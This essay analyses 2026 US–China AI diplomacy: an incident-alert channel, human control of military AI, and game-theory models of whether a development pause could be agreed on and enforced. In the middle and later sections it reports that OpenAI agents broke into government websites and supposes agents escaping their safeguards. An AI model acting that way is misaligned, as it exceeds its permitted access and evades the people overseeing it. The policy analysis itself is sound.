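When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to the Chinese account of the talks, Xi said the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Two months later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two countries still had to settle the details of the channel.

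The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstanding each other. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

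Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

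Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, when NBC asked Trump what he meant by having guardrails on a minimal basis, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement on military decisions would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

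The agreement on military decisions may change little, because neither government is known to want a machine to start a war by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. Even if an officer approved every recommendation within seconds, a human would still be involved in each decision.

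The incident channel has a clearer use, and a state gains little by abusing it. Veja mentions that AI agents made by OpenAI, an American company, had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government websites. If an escaped agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think the American government had ordered it, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent a crisis.

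Trump and Xi have not agreed to any limits on AI development. A company in either country could train a model a hundred times larger than any before it without breaking any agreement between the two leaders.

### What advocates propose

The most detailed proposal for a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost everything of economic importance, though the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap, and ban research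 that led towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that new methods of developing AI could make their agreement less effective, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The world would also lose some of the benefits that better AI could bring to medicine, science and growth, which is why most proposals for a limit include a way to end it.

A cap on computing power also weakens over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. If the computing power needed for a given result halved each year, then after three years developers could train models within the cap that would have needed eight times the cap when it began.

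The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its Plan A that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited centres.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that a truce is more attractive when the two countries are nearly level. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a truce is worth 60 to each. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 90 from racing, so it refuses the truce. If their chances are even, each expects 50, so both prefer the truce. But a country that prefers a truce to a race might still prefer to agree to the truce and then cheat.

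### What opponents fear

Opponents think the United States would be foolish to risk its lead over China. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, and that American companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. If American companies obeyed a limit and Chinese ones secretly broke it, the lead could disappear before Washington was sure of the violation. No court could make China comply, and the United States could not recover the lost time.

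In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Thousands of people had just signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. A month earlier, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment. A ban that only the United States adopted would plainly give China that advantage, but a mutual ban would do so only if China cheated and the United States found out too late.

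There are reasons to think China might cheat. Liao says its army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. As the country that is behind, China also has an obvious interest in persuading the United States to slow down. Xi gives up nothing by calling for cooperation, and he would say the same things if he planned to exploit an agreement.

A government willing to accept limits if its rival did would say the same thing, and would also invest heavily as long as no agreement existed, so Alibaba's plan is weak evidence either way. Beijing has similar reasons to suspect Washington. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent. A mutual freeze would also lock in the American lead, so China might refuse one even if it sincerely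 wanted limits, as the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964 when it was behind.

Opponents can add that, given the present relationship, the two countries can agree on little more than they already have. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it. KJZZ describes the results of his trip as mostly agreements to keep talking. Some American politicians want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but Congress can't negotiate with Xi. Bessent favors cooperating on shared dangers and continuing to compete on everything else, and a government could take that position without believing AI is safe.

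### When stopping would serve a state's own interest

Three preprints from 2026 examine parts of this dispute more formally, though most of the numbers in them are guesses. In May, Roussel and colleagues asked whether a purely self-interested state could ever prefer to stop. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition.

In the paper's model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly and safely but can still reach superintelligence first. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −H. The paper's term for H is the "cost of uncontrolled AI", but I use H in the formula below to distinguish it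 from C, the cost of trying.

If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause when

H ≥ W × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × chance that the rival wins if both pause ÷ risk from racing − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and equals the risk from racing divided by the technology's uncertainty. If the risk is 0.15 and the uncertainty is 0.1, B is 1.5. For two equal states with W at 1, the right-hand side is then 1 × 0.777 × 0.5 ÷ 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6.

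If the rival is racing, pausing is much less attractive, and H has to be at least 8.9 for a state to pause. So when H is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't. This is a stag hunt, and Roussel and colleagues call it the world of trust. Whatever they expect, both states race when H is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9.

| Two equal states | Both can agree to pause if H is at least | Each pauses even if the other races if H is at least |
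|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertain technology (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

An H of 1.6 means that the gap in value between losing and a catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. Anyone who takes the catastrophe to be human extinction will probably put H far higher. It is harder to say whether governments believe the 15 percent risk figure, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5 percent, H would have to be 2.9 instead of 1.6. The paper also uses the risk figure to set how much speed a state gains by cutting corners, though a developer could take a large risk for very little speed.

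Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger. They cite opinion polls, the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his remarks in Shenzhen don't fit the trend either, though he said AI was something to watch carefully. The model shows that two frightened states could both want to stop, but it also omits monitoring, so it doesn't show how either would know that the other had stopped.

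### A pause that gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At the start, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and it has less left to pick up as it gets closer.

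Now suppose both sides stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips to serve their customers, so that computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that secretly resumes development a year into the pause has more chips, so it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover this and resume its own development.

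Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it resumes racing and both get 1.0. A country that would be caught with probability p therefore has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p from cheating, which is no better than complying once p reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

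Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. In Gan's example, 1.5 pays for monitoring that would take 18 months on average to discover a secret programme. The table applies that limit at different dates.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Chance of catching it in time | Enough to deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 49% | Yes |
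| 12 | 8.6 months | 38% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 33% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 27% | No |

The chance falls below 32 percent after month 18.9, and the agreement can no longer hold. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

With these payoffs, both countries are exploiters. The pause still holds for a year and a half without any trust, which supports those who put verification first. But deterring cheating doesn't make a country safe against it, because when the chance of detection is just enough to deter a breakout, a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that insisted on catching nine breakouts in ten would have to pay 5.2 for monitoring at the start, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

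Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides some of the values he assigns to the outcomes, and the other payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also illustrative. (He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked its output.) The date moves a great deal when these inputs change:

| Change | Last month at which the pause can hold |
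|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

In this model, the clock runs because computing power grows, so an agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would stop it. But both countries would then have to give up serving more customers as well as building better models. Gan doesn't consider such an agreement because he assumes that computing power grows whatever an agreement contains.

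The monitoring cost also leaves out the transparency–security trade-off, though inspectors in a data centre might learn about military work or company secrets.

Gan finds that a very high risk of catastrophe can make a pause impossible to enforce, which should worry people who argue for an agreement because the stakes are high. His main example assumes that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80 percent in the scenario he borrows from the AI Futures Project. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused than join the race after catching the follower breaking the pause. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so an agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger from full-speed development is much smaller, 25 percent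 for a country developing AI without rivals, the two countries gain so little by cooperating that the pause fails almost at once.

### Does it help to be nearly level?

The models give mixed support to Goldstein and Salib's claim. Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates near parity, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. But their own formula suggests that a mutual pause is easier to agree on near parity. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, it will agree to a pause once H reaches 0.4, but the follower won't agree until H reaches 2.8, because it expects to lose if it plays safe. Both have to agree, so H must be at least 2.8, compared with 1.6 for equals.

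They may be thinking of a much larger lead. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning pauses even if the follower races, which is less dangerous than a race between equals but involves no agreement.

Gan finds that equal computing power makes a pause harder to keep. In his example, a pause can begin only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so no pause could begin. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin, but by his formula it would hold for only about five months.

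An equal split of what each country would win has the opposite effect. In the main example, each country would get half of the strategic control at stake in a race. If the leader would get 60 percent, the follower has less to gain from a truce, and the pause holds only until month 2.9. So Goldstein and Salib seem right about willingness to sign, at least in these models. But a rival that is level because it has plenty of chips can break out faster after signing.

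This makes the effect of chip restrictions hard to judge. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader about 1.3 more months to respond, and halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's discoveries gives it 2.9 more months. But if restrictions also make the leader more likely to win, the follower has less reason to keep the agreement. American officials who want a limit on development may therefore care more about protecting their companies' research than about limiting China's access to chips, though the numbers behind that comparison are as uncertain as the model's other estimates.

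### How a limit would end

Finke presented his paper at a workshop in Seoul in July. It has no mathematical model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap, and asks when they should raise it. States will be less willing to enter an agreement if they can't see a way out. He surveyed earlier treaties and found none with exact conditions for ending the whole treaty.

The obvious condition for lifting the cap is that AI has become safe enough, but nobody knows how to measure that. The parties could appoint a council of experts to decide, but the council might weigh the dangers differently from the governments, and companies that wanted the cap lifted would try to pass its tests without making their systems safer. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race.

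Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would last for a fixed period, and an organisation set up at the start would work out the conditions for what followed. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large AI data centre if it suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest builders have taken about four months. If builders get faster, the notice period should be shorter.

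If Gan is roughly right, the fixed period should also be short. A party that doubts it can detect a breakout after 19 months could plan to review the agreement after 12 months, when its rival would still need more than eight months to catch up.

Finke assumes that a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation. Some researchers have proposed stronger enforcement, in which the parties would hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres and could shut them down by withholding a key. Detecting a violation would then trigger an automatic response, but a government would have to let a rival switch off computers its economy depended on.

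### What would change the decision

The opening formula gives very different results for the incident channel and a limit on development. In the table, as in the first worked example, the rival has a 0.3 chance of being a conditional cooperator, and 30 percent of exploiters sign in order to cheat. The 49 percent comes from Gan's example, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Success adds | Cheating subtracts | Cost of trying | Balance |
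|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, no monitoring | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Limit on development, 49% of cheats caught in time | 3 | 10.7 | 1 | −8.7 |
| Same, with 90% caught | 3 | 2.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Same, with 90% caught and less harm from cheating | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | +1.2 |

If the rival is sincere, the channel has a 50% chance of success and the limit has a 10% chance. Success is worth 5 for the channel and 100 for the limit. Abuse of the channel is a loss of 1, while being cheated on the limit is a loss of 100 in the second and third rows and 40 in the last. Someone who supports the channel and opposes the limit could be using the same estimate of China's intentions for both.

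The value of an agreement depends on how dangerous a race would be and how much of that danger a limit would remove. An agreement would be less valuable if developers showed that they could reliably control each new generation of models, and more valuable if agents kept escaping from well-designed safeguards. It would also be less valuable if countries outside the agreement turned out to be close behind, since a limit would then only delay the danger.

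Use of the incident channel could give each country some evidence of the other's sincerity. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of an agent, and Beijing told Washington before American intelligence found out. If 60 percent of conditional cooperators would do that and 30 percent of exploiters would, one report should raise Washington's estimate of the chance that China is sincere from 30 to 46 percent. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre would be a stronger signal, because a country would give up more by doing it.

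Either government could test its detection methods without the other's help by hiding clusters of chips on its own territory and seeing how long its analysts took to find them. Finding nine out of ten within a few months would be a strong argument for talks. But limits would become much harder to check if developers learned to train advanced models on a few chips in each of many ordinary buildings.

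The loss from being cheated depends on how valuable a lead is, which observers can also watch. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the highest level of AI first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive while it is ahead. The loss looks limited if Chinese developers keep matching American models within months and neither country gains a lasting military advantage from being ahead. It looks much larger if AI systems begin to speed up their own development so much that a rival can't close a lead of a few months.

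Seeking an agreement has so far had little downside, since neither country has slowed its companies for the sake of the dialogue. But with a lead of seven months, the United States could not safely stop for a year while diplomats negotiated, even if Gan is right that a leader who stops keeps its lead for longer than the gap suggests. Watching how quickly Chinese models closed the gap after any slowdown by American companies, whatever the reason for it, would test Gan's claim.
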